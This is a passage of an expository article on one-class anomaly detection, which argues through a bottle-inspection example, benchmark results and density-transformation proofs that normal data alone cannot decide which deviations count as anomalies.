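# What Counts as an Anomaly When a Detector Learns Only from Normal Data

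## What a learner trained only on normal examples is asked to do

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning concerned with finding observations unlike the rest. Banks use it to detect fraud, network operators to detect intruders, and factories to find defective goods. In many of these settings the system is a one-class learner, which means it trains only on examples that somebody takes to be normal. It then gives each new input an anomaly score, a number used to rank inputs from most normal to most deviant. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as "an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Much of the difficulty is that the same normal examples fit many concepts of normality, and which inputs count as deviant depends on the concept used.

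### Five photographs

Take a camera above a conveyor belt. Its training set consists of a few hundred photographs of intact green bottles, all standing upright in daylight. After training, five new images arrive:

- a drinks can;
- a green bottle with a crack in it;
- an intact brown bottle;
- an intact green bottle at dusk;
- an intact green bottle in daylight, speckled with noise from the camera's sensor.

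Which of them should raise an alarm depends on who runs the belt. A recycling plant that collects green glass needs to remove the can and the brown bottle. A bottling company needs to detect the crack, and the engineer who maintains the camera wants to know about the noise. Researchers call the can a semantic anomaly, meaning a kind of object not seen in training, while the crack and the noise are low-level anomalies, which alter only local detail.

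The training photographs fit all of these users equally well. They show only intact green bottles, sunlit and cleanly photographed, so the rule "alarm unless green" raises no alarms on the training set, and neither does "alarm unless intact". Five images can be divided into alarms and non-alarms in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and all 32 are compatible with raising no alarms on the training photographs.

A plant that flagged all five would stop its belt every evening. The instruction to flag whatever differs is also incomplete, because no two photographs are identical. Each new bottle stands in a slightly different position or catches a reflection in a different place. The detector has to ignore some differences, and it can't tell which ones from the photographs.

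Real datasets reflect someone's choice about which differences count as anomalies. *MVTec AD* (Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues, 2019), a widely used collection of industrial images, includes a bottle category with 209 intact bottles for training and 20 intact and 63 defective ones for testing. The team photographed the objects under highly controlled lighting, but deliberately varied it for some of them. For the successor dataset, MVTec AD 2, MVTec photographed both normal and defective test objects under lighting that may not appear in the training images. One part of the test data repeats the same scenes under changed light. A detector that treats a change in lighting as a defect does badly on this dataset, because MVTec decided that lighting should not matter.

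What a factory counts as a defect can also change. Saito, Kamiya and Hotta (2026), in *Novel Anomaly Detection Scenarios and Evaluation Metrics*, point out that a tiny scratch or a speck of dust may be acceptable under one specification and a defect under the next, with no change in the image. *Language-guided Open-world Video Anomaly Detection under Weak Supervision* (2025) notes a similar problem in surveillance video, where a scene may give no clue whether smoking is permitted, so the status of a smoker depends on a policy outside the video. *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) writes the correct label for a frame as a function F(V, z) of the video V and a supplied definition z. A one-class learner receives examples of V but not the definition z.

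### Why the anomalies are missing

There are often too few anomalies to train an ordinary classifier. Bergmann and colleagues observe that manufacturers tune their processes to minimize defects, and inspectors often do not know beforehand what kinds of defect will appear. Ruff and colleagues add that collecting anomalies can be expensive, since recording how an industrial machine fails may mean wrecking it, and labelling a rare disease takes a pathologist's time.

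Anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly, so even a large labelled sample of anomalies rarely represents the whole class. Examples of cracked bottles help a system learn about cracks but do little to prepare it for a wasp in the neck of a bottle. Researchers therefore model the normal data, which they can sample, and treat departures from the model as suspect.

### Anomalies as a region of low density

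The standard formal version, which Ruff and colleagues set out, treats each input as a point x in a data space. For a photograph, x can simply be the list of its pixel values. Normal inputs follow a probability distribution P⁺, the law of normal data, and p⁺(x) is its density at x: high where normal inputs crowd together, low where they are scarce. Anomalies are the points at which the density does not exceed some threshold τ ≥ 0:

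A = {x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ}.

The threshold depends on α, the fraction of normal inputs we are willing to flag by mistake. C(α) is the region with the smallest volume among all those that hold at least 1 − α of the probability. It consists of exactly the points whose density is above a matching threshold τ(α), and the detector flags every point outside it. A larger α shrinks the region, so the detector catches more anomalies but also raises more false alarms.

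If normal data follow the standard bell curve and α = 0.05, C(α) is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, and the density at its ends is about 0.058. The half-line of all numbers above −1.645 also holds 95% of the probability, so a detector built on it has the same false-alarm rate as one built on the interval. But the half-line detector accepts 3 and rejects −1.8, while the interval detector does the opposite. Error rates on normal data can't show which detector is better. The interval is C(α) only because the definition calls for the smallest region, and the half-line is infinitely long.

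That preference makes sense only if normal data is concentrated. The concentration assumption is that, for some density threshold, the region where density exceeds the threshold is non-empty and small in volume. Most of the probability must sit in a bounded part of the space, though normal data as a whole need not have fixed limits (the bell curve has none). Photographs of green bottles plausibly meet this assumption, since almost all random arrangements of pixels look like static rather than bottles. Anomalies may lie anywhere. Both volume and density depend on the coordinates used to describe the data.

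All five test images differ from the training photographs in some respect, so all five may well fall into A. The formula accounts for how rare an input is but not for what the user wants to find.

### Three ways to compute a score

Nobody knows p⁺ for photographs of bottles, so a method has to estimate it or a substitute for it. Ruff and colleagues sort most methods into three families.

One-class classification draws a boundary around the normal data without estimating the density everywhere. Its classic form, support vector data description (SVDD), fits a ball with centre c and radius R to the training points. It minimises R² plus a penalty for each training point left outside, and a setting ν caps the fraction of such points. A new input gets the score ‖x − c‖² − R², which is positive outside the ball. The points may be raw pixels or features. Deep SVDD trains a neural network to place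 normal images close to c and uses the squared distance from c as the score. A detector can raise false alarms or miss anomalies, but normal data can be used to estimate only the false alarm rate, which an enormous ball would reduce to zero. SVDD therefore keeps the ball small as a substitute for minimising the rate of missed anomalies. Ruff and colleagues derive this substitution from the assumption that anomalies are spread evenly over the data space. Without further constraints, Deep SVDD also has a degenerate solution in which the network maps every image to c, which minimises the objective but makes anomalies undetectable.

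Density models estimate p⁺ from the training points. The usual score is −log p̂(x), where p̂ is the estimated density, so inputs where p̂ is low score high. The simplest model fits a single Gaussian, which ranks inputs by Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the mean relative to the spread of the data. A kernel density estimator places a small bump on every training point and adds the bumps up. Normalizing flows, neural networks made of invertible layers, can compute an exact model density even for images. Density estimation solves a larger problem than the task requires, because a full density determines the regions C(α) for every α. For classical estimators such as the kernel method, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

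Reconstruction methods learn to copy normal inputs under some restriction. An autoencoder, for example, compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Training minimises the squared difference between the original x and the copy x̂, and this difference, ‖x − x̂‖², is also the anomaly score. An autoencoder trained on intact bottles should rebuild a cracked bottle with a smooth surface, so that the crack appears as error. The training objective does not ensure this either, because a network that copies every input perfectly, cracks included, also has zero error on normal images. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder form of this problem, called over-generalization, in which the network also rebuilds anomalies well. The paper's detector reconstructs the features of a pretrained vision network instead of pixels, and it counters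 over-generalization partly by switching off random units during training.

### From scores to verdicts

A detector's score only ranks images. Suppose a detector has produced the scores below for the five test images and one more ordinary bottle, and that it has two users, a sorter who wants to remove foreign objects and a glass inspector who wants to find only cracks.

| Image | Anomaly score | Sorter wants an alarm | Inspector wants an alarm |
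|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 9 | yes | no |
| Green bottle at dusk | 7 | no | no |
| Brown bottle | 6 | no | no |
| Green bottle, sensor noise | 4 | no | no |
| Cracked green bottle | 3 | no | yes |
| Ordinary green bottle | 1 | no | no |

With a threshold of 5, the can, the dusk image and the brown bottle trigger alarms. The sorter gets one correct alarm and two false ones, and can remove the false ones by raising the threshold to 8. The inspector gets three false alarms and misses the crack. To catch it, the inspector has to lower the threshold to 3, and then five of the six images trigger alarms.

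AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector ranks inputs, without requiring a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The same detector scores give different AUROCs depending on which images count as anomalies. For the sorter, the can outscores all five other images, so the AUROC is 5/5 = 1.0. For the inspector, the crack outscores only the ordinary bottle, so the AUROC is 1/5 = 0.2. For a user who wants the can, the brown bottle and the crack flagged, six of the nine pairs of an anomaly and a normal image are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.67.

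Ruff and colleagues caution that AUROC can look too favourable when anomalies are very rare. A fraud team with time to check twenty alarms a day cares how many of the top twenty are genuine, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that many will be.

On the bottle images in MVTec AD, the nine methods that Ruff and colleagues compared ranged from 67.0% to 99.6% AUROC. *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 100%. These defects are now easy to detect, but Bergmann and colleagues produced them by hand, in three groups. A perfect score on them does not show how a detector would rank a brown bottle or a bottle photographed at dusk.

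### Underspecified tasks, scarce data and dirty data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the solution to a problem underspecified if many distinct solutions work equally well. They compare this to a system of linear equations with too few independent equations. The equation x + y = 10 allows 3 and 7, or 9 and 1, and repeating it does not narrow the choice. In machine learning, they apply the term to a training procedure that can return many models with equally good results on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently on other inputs.

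Held-out data from a one-class learner's training distribution contain only more normal examples, such as green bottles in daylight. They can reveal false alarms but not missed anomalies, because they contain no anomalies.

Detectors trained on the same normal data can perform very differently on the same anomalies. Ruff and colleagues trained nine detectors on the same images of handwritten digits and measured how well each one separated clean digits from corrupted ones. When the corruption was a pair of inverted stripes, all nine scored at least 99.9%. When it was a change of brightness, eight scored at least 99%, but the deep one-class method scored 13.7%, so it usually ranked the altered digits as *more* normal than the clean ones. On rescaled digits, that method scored highest, at 79.8%, against 40.4% for the autoencoder and 7.5% for the Gaussian. The methods differed in their inductive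 bias, which is whatever in a method other than the data makes it prefer one solution. The nine methods do not share one training objective, so this comparison is less tightly controlled than those of D'Amour and colleagues, who found diverging behaviour among models that differed only in their random seed.

Scarce data is a separate problem. A learner trained on ten bottles may misjudge how much normal bottles vary and flag an ordinary reflection. More photographs fix that, and modern detectors need few. Guo and colleagues report an average of 98.7% AUROC on MVTec AD from eight normal images per category, against 99.9% with the full training set, though their pretrained network had already learned from many other images. No amount of data fixes underspecification, because someone who knew p⁺ exactly would know how rare a bottle at dusk is but still not know whether to flag it.

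Adding dusk photographs to the training set would change the outcome, but it would also change the data, and it amounts to deciding that dusk is normal. Saito and colleagues do this deliberately. In one scenario, a factory decides to accept broken wire grids, so the researchers move half of the "broken" images into the training set and count the other half as normal in the test.

A training set is contaminated when some of its supposedly normal examples are unnoticed anomalies. The training distribution is then a mixture, (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻, where P⁻ is the distribution of anomalies and η their share. A learner that trains on cracked bottles comes to treat cracks as normal. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) describes such contamination as frequent in practice and severely harmful. The paper's method compares each training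 point with its reconstruction early in an autoencoder's training, and removes points that fall in sparse regions of the resulting space. Cleaning by rarity raises the bottle question again inside the training set, because it might remove a single photograph taken at dusk along with a cracked bottle. Even a perfect cleaner would only restore the original example, in which every training photograph is normal and all 32 patterns of alarms remain open.

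## The kinds of deviation and how purpose decides between them

A user who wants to narrow down those 32 patterns of alarms can start by naming a kind of deviation. Researchers have several overlapping vocabularies for these kinds. The terms help describe what a detector finds, but someone still has to decide which kinds deserve an alarm.

### Points, contexts and groups

Ruff and colleagues describe three established types of anomaly. A point anomaly is a single observation that is odd on its own, such as an illegal transaction or a picture of a damaged product. A contextual anomaly is odd only in its circumstances. For example, a mean daily temperature below freezing would be an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but not in Antarctica. A group anomaly is a set of related observations that are odd together, even if each one looks ordinary. If the camera above the conveyor belt delivers the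 same picture of a green bottle forty times in a row, every picture is normal, but the belt has probably stopped.

For contextual anomalies, the definition of an anomaly as a point of low density must use the conditional density p⁺(x | t), where t stands for the time, place or other circumstances. This can differ sharply from the overall density. *Out of Context* (Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a raised heart rate, which is normal during exercise but may signal an emergency at rest. Suppose a monitor records someone who rests half the time and exercises half the time. Resting rates follow a bell curve with a mean of 65 beats a minute and a standard deviation of 10, while exercise rates follow one with a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 15. The pooled density is about 0.013 at 140 beats and 0.0004 at 100, so a detector that ignores context treats 100 as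 about thirty times rarer than 140. But if the person is lying in bed, 140 is much more alarming than 100.

More pooled data would not help, because different contexts can produce the same pooled distribution. A heart-rate histogram with peaks at 65 and 140 might come from adults who rest and exercise, or from a hospital that monitors resting adults and newborns. Wilkinghoff and colleagues also reject scoring each observation under every context. If the detector keeps the most favourable score, it accepts a resting patient at 140 because that rate is normal during exercise, and if it keeps the least favourable, it raises an alarm for everyone who exercises.

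Sometimes the context is visible in the image itself. In *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Stricker and Rambach (2026) compare a runner on a track with a runner on a highway. They prove that if a detector computes identical features for the two images, it must classify both the same way and so get one wrong. Their short proof holds for any decision rule, but it doesn't establish how often the features are identical in practice.

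To find out, they built a benchmark called CAAD, with 23,000 synthetic training images and 1,026 real test photographs. Six anomaly detectors based on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, scored between 45% and 62% AUROC. The team's own detector, which represents the subject and its surroundings separately before combining them, scored 80%. It scored 63% using only the subject and 59% using only the surroundings, as expected if the anomaly lies in the combination. All of these detectors trained on labelled anomalies, which a one-class learner lacks. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small general-purpose model that handles images and text, reached 73% with no training on the task, so image models in general don't share the weakness of the six CLIP-based detectors.

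### Low-level and semantic anomalies

Ruff and colleagues add the distinction between low-level and semantic anomalies to the three older types. The distinction refers to levels in a feature hierarchy, which runs from edges and textures up to objects and scenes in images, and from characters and words up to topics in text. A typo is a low-level anomaly, and a news article filed under the wrong topic is a semantic one.

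This assumes that each input x depends on a concept y, such as the class of an object, and on continuous factors z, such as its size and orientation. Normal inputs then have a conditional density p⁺(x | z, y). The cracked bottle is an improbable image of a bottle of that size and position. The can has a value of y that never occurs in the normal data.

Pixel distance may rank the two kinds of anomaly quite differently from how a person would. Ruff and colleagues illustrate this with cats as the normal class and a dog as the anomaly, where one white cat is closer to the dog in pixel space than to the other cats. A detector that measures pixel distance to the nearest training photograph may pass the dog if the white cat is in the training set, or raise a false alarm on the white cat if only the other cats are. A detector of semantic anomalies needs features such as whiskers, slit pupils and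 the shape of the snout, which are hard to learn without labels.

Some writers also separate anomalies from outliers and novelties. If cats are the normal class, a dog would be an anomaly, a rare breed such as the LaPerm would be an outlier, and a new breed would be a novelty. The terms differ mainly in what should happen next. People investigate anomalies, often discard outliers as measurement error, and update the model when a novelty appears. Ruff and colleagues use one word for all three because the methods for detecting them are essentially the same, so a high score doesn't indicate which response is appropriate.

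### Right parts in a wrong arrangement

A crate with five intact bottles and an empty sixth slot has no scratches or foreign objects in it. Researchers call the missing bottle a logical anomaly because each part is acceptable but the whole breaks a rule. MVTec's dataset for such cases, MVTec LOCO AD, has 3,644 images in five categories. It contains structural anomalies (scratches, dents, contamination) and logical ones, such as a permitted object in the wrong place or a missing part. *Normality Prior Guided Multi-Semantic Fusion Network for Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives a broken pushpin as an example of a structural anomaly and too many pushpins in a compartment as an example of a logical one.

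Most industrial detectors are built on the assumption that an anomaly changes the appearance of some local region. *EviRef* (2026) notes that this assumption fails for logical anomalies. PatchCore, a widely used detector, stores features of small patches from normal images and looks for patches in a new image that match none of them. It can therefore miss a logical anomaly such as an extra pushpin, because all of the pushpin's patches resemble ones from normal images.

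*VID-AD* (Nakata, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of detector on logical rules alone. The dataset has 10,395 images of ten staged manufacturing scenes, each with two rules. One scene must contain two bolts, two washers and two nuts, and the bolts must be in the left bin, the washers in the middle bin and the nuts in the right bin. The team photographed every scene under five conditions: on a white background, on cables, on mesh, in low light and out of focus. Each combination of scene and condition is a separate task with 50 normal training images.

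PatchCore averaged 44.5% AUROC and PaDiM, another patch-based method, averaged 37.8%, both worse than guessing. The best existing method, CSAD, which divides an image into components, reached 66.2%. Nakata and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to distracting backgrounds and lighting. But PatchCore did worst on the plain white background, at 40.4%, so the rules themselves seem to be the main obstacle. Each detector was trained and tested under a single condition, so the results do not show what happens when the lighting changes after training.

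The team's own method scored 83.1%. A vision-language model describes each image, following a prompt written for the scene that asks for types, colours, counts, positions and relative lengths. A text model then learns to distinguish these descriptions from altered ones with, say, a wrong colour or count. The prompt names the relevant attributes, whose unusual values the user wants flagged, and leaves out nuisance attributes such as lighting, whose unusual values the user wants ignored. PatchCore and PaDiM had no such information, so the gap in scores reflects the information people supplied as well as how the methods work.

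A detector that is good at one kind of anomaly is not necessarily good at another. *LogiCo* (2026) reports that several methods designed for logical anomalies lag well behind on subtle structural defects. The paper's own detector reaches 96.3% AUROC on MVTec LOCO AD and roughly matches the best methods on structural benchmarks, so one detector can handle both kinds. A score that pools the two kinds can hide a failure on one of them. *Hypergraph Normal World Models for Logical Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports AUROC separately for 83 logical and 90 structural anomalies. A detector that was perfect on the structural ones and no better than chance on the logical ones would still have a pooled AUROC of 76%.

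### Semantic shift and covariate shift

Work on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift. An OOD detector, often used alongside a classifier, flags inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe data as pairs of an input and a label. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the labels stay the same, as when a classifier of animal photographs receives sketches of the same animals. In semantic shift, new labels appear, such as a species absent from training.

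The can is a semantic shift. The crack, the dusk light and the sensor noise are all covariate shifts, because the image still shows a green bottle. Yang and colleagues therefore place industrial inspection under covariate shift, along with the recognition of forged artworks. But a bottling company wants an alarm for the crack and not for the dusk light, so deciding to detect covariate shift does not settle which images its detector should flag.

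Whether a deviation is a covariate shift or a semantic shift also depends on the labels. If Y can only be "bottle" or "not a bottle", the brown bottle is a covariate shift. For the recycler, whose category is green glass, it is a semantic shift. Even a crack is a semantic shift if an inspector labels bottles "intact" or "cracked".

*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) defines semantic and covariate shifts in a way that doesn't require labels. It splits an image into low frequencies (broad areas of light and colour) and high frequencies (edges and fine grain). A shift is semantic if the low frequencies change but their relationship to the high frequencies doesn't, and covariate if the low frequencies stay the same but that relationship changes. Sensor noise counts as a covariate shift, as most people would expect. But dusk darkens the whole picture,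 which changes the low frequencies, so on a literal reading it could count as semantic.

### Purpose comes first

If the categories depend on labels, it matters who chose the labels and for what purpose. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that OOD detection means little until someone specifies a context, by which they mean the application. The application determines which factors of variation matter when their values are unusual. This use of "context" differs from its use in "contextual anomalies", where it refers to an observation's surroundings.

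Ahmed and Courville give the example of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. For a system that classifies scenes, the picture is an anomaly because the task depends on the composition of the room. For a system that recognizes objects, only the identity of the object in the foreground matters, and the odd room should not stop the system from recognizing it. They argue that wanting a recognizer to be less certain about an object in a strange place amounts to wanting a biased model, one that relies on where objects usually appear.

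Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, agree that an unseen viewpoint of a familiar object need not be a novelty. But they want a detector to reject anything from outside the source distribution, because a classifier's measured error rate is guaranteed to hold only within that distribution. The purpose of this broad rule is to protect that guarantee. A user who cares about the guarantee should want an alarm for the bottle at dusk, even if the classifier gets it right.

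### Are only semantic shifts worth detecting?

Ahmed and Courville go further and say that OOD detection is well-motivated "only when the distributional shift is semantic in nature". They argue that systems should be robust to other changes, such as camera and image-compression artefacts.

Industrial inspection is a counterexample if "semantic" refers to high-level content such as an object's identity. A cracked bottle is still a bottle, but the inspector is looking for the crack. Ahmed and Courville nearly concede this when they write that one-class modelling is typically used in practice to find variations of the same object, often subtle ones.

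Another purpose is to monitor data quality. An engineer who maintains a camera wants to detect noise and compression artefacts, not a can in a sharp, well-lit photograph. Anyone who removes measurement errors from a dataset also has to detect them first. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as two independent axes, each with its own use. A detector of semantic shift can flag a bicycle as an unknown concept, while a detector of covariate shift can signal that night has fallen and that a system may perform worse, even though every object is familiar.

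A good enough classifier may work at night and need no warning, which is one possible defense of Ahmed and Courville. This defense does not help the engineer or the inspector, because they are not classifying objects.

The claim does hold on a weaker reading. Ahmed and Courville define semantic factors relative to the context, as the ones whose deviation concerns us, so the crack is semantic for the bottler and the noise is semantic for the engineer. The claim then means only that people should detect what matters to them, which is true but does not favour objects over scratches. Only their demand for a stated context carries over to one-class learning.

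Even "covariate shift" may be too coarse a target. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) emphasizes differences between shifts of the same type because they carry different risks and need different interventions. For example, denoising might fix a grainy picture of a bottle but would not help one taken in the dark.

### Test sets as definitions

Researchers who compare detectors seldom have a factory or a recycling plant to consult about which deviations matter. Without a stated purpose, they use the labels in a test set to determine what counts as an anomaly.

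**One class against the rest.** Yang and colleagues give the usual example, which uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The detector trains on one digit and must flag the other nine. Researchers repeat this for each digit, so every test image is normal in one round and an anomaly in the other nine. A badly smudged 7 still counts as normal in the round for sevens, so a detector scores better if it ignores smudges.

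Ahmed and Courville discourage this design because it borrows a dataset made for telling many classes apart, and real one-class problems seldom involve such distinct categories. Park, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *What Is Wrong with One-Class Anomaly Detection?*, object that normal data may contain several hidden classes. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, into "things" and "living". A dog, which would be an anomaly if only cats were normal, is normal when the normal class is all living things. With living things as the normal class, Deep SVDD scored 52.7% AUROC, close to chance. The team's method, which sorts the normal images into clusters and then trains a classifier on them, scored 72.8%.

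**A held-out class.** Ahmed and Courville recommend treating one class of a dataset as the anomaly. They train a classifier on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, test whether its scores single out images of the tenth, and repeat this with each class held out. Normal and anomalous images come from the same collection, so a detector is less able to separate them by differences in how the data was gathered. For finer distinctions, they propose five groups from ImageNet: 12 types of hound, 10 of car, 9 of snake, 6 of spider and 6 of fungus. Holding out each type in turn also guards against accidents of photography. For instance, ringneck snakes usually appear in somebody's hand, so a detector could flag them by noticing the hand instead of the snake.

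Because anomalies are rare in these tests, Ahmed and Courville measure average precision instead of AUROC. They rank the images from most to least suspicious, note at each true anomaly what share of the images so far are anomalies, and average those shares. A random ranking scores about the overall share of anomalies, which is 10% for CIFAR-10. A standard method that uses the classifier's confidence averaged 34.9% there, ranging from 14.1% for cars to 49.1% for deer. On the snakes it scored 18.6%, against 11.1% by chance. Training the classifier to also predict an image's rotation raised the CIFAR-10 average to 40.2%, but the gain on the hounds was less than one point.

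**The anomalies can come from a different dataset than the normal images.** Ahmed and Courville suspected that low-level statistics were enough to tell such datasets apart. In an appendix, they scored images by their likelihood under a model that doesn't represent objects, a mixture of three Gaussians fitted to the pixel values of CIFAR-10 channel by channel.

| Source of the anomalies | Average precision of the pixel model |
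|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.84% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.03% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.06% |
| LSUN, resized | 99.77% |
| iSUN, resized | 99.21% |
| One held-out CIFAR-10 class (average of ten) | 11.17% |

Tests of one dataset against another usually contain about as many anomalies as normal images, so chance is near 50% in the first five rows. In the last row it is near 10%. The pixel model is almost perfect on four tests, but it is almost useless on held-out classes and does poorly on the cropped LSUN images, most of which are patches of uniform colour and texture. Measuring edge strength alone gave about 87.5% on the cropped images.

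Such tests can also label an image an anomaly only because of the collection it came from. TinyImageNet contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are also CIFAR-10 classes, so when CIFAR-10 is the normal data, a detector has to call a TinyImageNet dog an anomaly. *ClusterMine* (2025) cites an estimate that almost 60% of Places, a common source of anomalies for detectors trained on ImageNet, overlaps with ImageNet in content. Shafaei and colleagues found that a detector's accuracy looks too good if researchers tune it on the same outlier dataset that they use for testing. They instead tuned on one outlier dataset and tested on another, which in 2019 brought existing methods close to chance on larger, more realistic images.

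*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced tests in which covariate-shifted images of known classes count as normal. It found that leading detectors relied heavily on covariate shift and tended to misclassify these images. Not every later paper labels such images as normal. ImageNet-R consists of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses it in one setup as normal data with a covariate shift, so flagging a cartoon of a dog is a false alarm. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses it as anomalous data, so the detector should flag the same cartoon.

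A single ranking could satisfy both papers by placing photographs of known objects lowest, renditions of known objects in the middle and unknown objects at the top, but a single threshold could not, since the cartoon has to fall on one side of it. Detectors do not reliably produce that ranking. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that modern detectors flag ImageNet-R more readily than photographs of new classes. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested detectors on known and unknown objects under the same changes, such as changes in weather. Some existing detectors fell to an AUROC of around 0.5, and the paper's own method, which adapts during testing, did at least nine percentage points better than the alternatives. *TASTE* (2026) compared detectors on new classes, corrupted images, geometric distortions and deliberate attacks, and found that none was best on all of them.

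Defect datasets such as MVTec AD come closest to a real purpose. But Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* that the popular datasets do not capture the diversity of real production, and that new methods often fail in production. A stricter test can include pseudo-anomalies, which are normal products that look unusual only because of a nuisance attribute such as the camera angle.

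### Two verdicts on every bottle

For each of the five photographs from the conveyor belt, two users can reasonably disagree about whether the detector should raise an alarm. The kind of deviation is the same for both users in every photograph except the one of the brown bottle, where it depends on whose labels apply.

| Image | Kind of deviation | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks can | Semantic | A recycler who collects only green glass | An engineer who checks that the camera takes clear pictures |
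| Cracked green bottle | Low-level, structural | A bottler about to fill it | A recycler who will crush it anyway |
| Brown bottle | Semantic if colour is part of the label, otherwise covariate | A recycler who collects only green glass | An inspector who looks for cracks |
| Green bottle at dusk | Covariate | A technician who checks the lighting above the belt | A bottler who looks for damage |
| Green bottle with sensor noise | Low-level, covariate | An engineer who maintains the camera | A recycler who sorts by colour |

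## Why the distribution of normal data does not determine the anomalies

Two users who disagree about the bottle at dusk would still disagree if they knew the density p⁺ of normal inputs exactly. Knowing p⁺ exactly removes every estimation error, but it does not determine which inputs to flag.

### Many regions hold 95% of the data

Infinitely many regions contain 95% of the area under the standard bell curve. They include the usual interval from −1.96 to 1.96, the half-line above −1.645, and the interval from −2.33 to 1.75, which leaves out 1% on the left and 4% on the right. Others have gaps.

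About 5% of the probability in a standard normal distribution lies between −0.063 and 0.063. A detector that flags only this central interval and accepts everything else, including 10 and −400, has the same false-alarm rate as the usual detector, which flags the 5% in the tails. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, draw several such acceptance regions for the same distribution and ask how to choose the one that matches our intuition.

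Researchers have proposed rejecting the centre for data with many dimensions, although doing so looks absurd in one dimension. If x consists of 1,000 independent standard normal numbers, the density is highest at the origin, but the distance of x from the origin is almost always between 30 and 33.5, so a sample near the origin would be very surprising. A typicality test therefore accepts inputs whose log-density is close to the average and flags those whose density is unusually high or low.

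Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also find this choice arbitrary. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, typical sequences of a hundred flips have about 75 heads, and together they hold nearly all the probability. The sequence of a hundred heads is not typical, yet it is 3²⁵ (about 850 billion) times more probable than any particular sequence with 75 heads. If we replace one typical sequence in the accepted set with the hundred heads, the set stays the same size and gains probability. So a small set with high probability need not be the typical set.

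An essay from TransferLab, a group at the German organisation appliedAI, traces the puzzle about the centre to which property of the vectors we compare. Samples near the origin are rare only because there is so little space there, and any equally large region further out holds less probability. The centre is therefore the most normal place if we compare vectors by position, but if we compare them by length, a vector of length 2 among vectors of length 31 is plainly odd.

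### The smallest region depends on the units

The smallest-region rule behind C(α) excludes the lopsided intervals and the gap at the centre of the bell curve. But which region is smallest depends on the coordinates.

Suppose a furnace normally runs hot, and its absolute temperature X, as a fraction of the maximum, has density 2x between 0 and 1. The probability of a reading below x is x², so the 5% of readings with the lowest density are those below √0.05 ≈ 0.224. A detector built on this density raises an alarm when the furnace is cold.

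A second sensor measures radiated heat instead. Radiated heat is proportional to the fourth power of absolute temperature, so this sensor's reading, as a fraction of its maximum, is Z = X⁴. The probability of a reading below z is √z and the density is 1/(2√z), which falls as z rises. The least dense 5% is now where z is above 0.95² = 0.9025, which corresponds to x above about 0.975, so the second detector raises an alarm when the furnace is at its hottest.

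Both sensors watch the same furnace, and anyone can compute one reading from the other. The detectors disagree because the region that is shorter on one scale is longer on the other:

| Scale | Length of the region left after rejecting the coldest 5% | Length of the region left after rejecting the hottest 5% | The smallest-region rule rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, x | 0.776 | 0.975 | The coldest 5% |
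| Temperature squared, x² | 0.950 | 0.950 | No preference |
| Radiated heat, x⁴ | 0.9975 | 0.9025 | The hottest 5% |

On the middle scale every reading has the same density, so the rule gives no answer.

### How far a change of coordinates can go

The general rule behind the example is the change-of-variables formula. If f is an invertible map to new coordinates, then

p_f(X)(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |J(x)|,

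where J(x), the Jacobian determinant, is the factor by which f stretches volume near x. Density falls where f pushes points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. For f(x) = x⁴ the factor is 4x³, which is only 0.004 at x = 0.1 but nearly 4 at the top of the scale. Cold readings end up crowded together and hot ones spread out. Dividing 2x by 4x³ gives 1/(2x²), which is the density 1/(2√z) again. Probabilities do not change: the coldest 5% of readings are still 5% of readings.

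Le Lan and Dinh prove that a continuous, invertible change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of points by density. Their Proposition 1 starts from a density p⁺ that is positive everywhere on a convex region. For any continuous score s that stays above some fixed positive number, there is such a change of coordinates that makes the density at the new location of x exactly s(x).

The proof is a construction. Leave every coordinate alone except the last, x_D, and replace that one with

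∫₀^{x_D} p⁺(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt.

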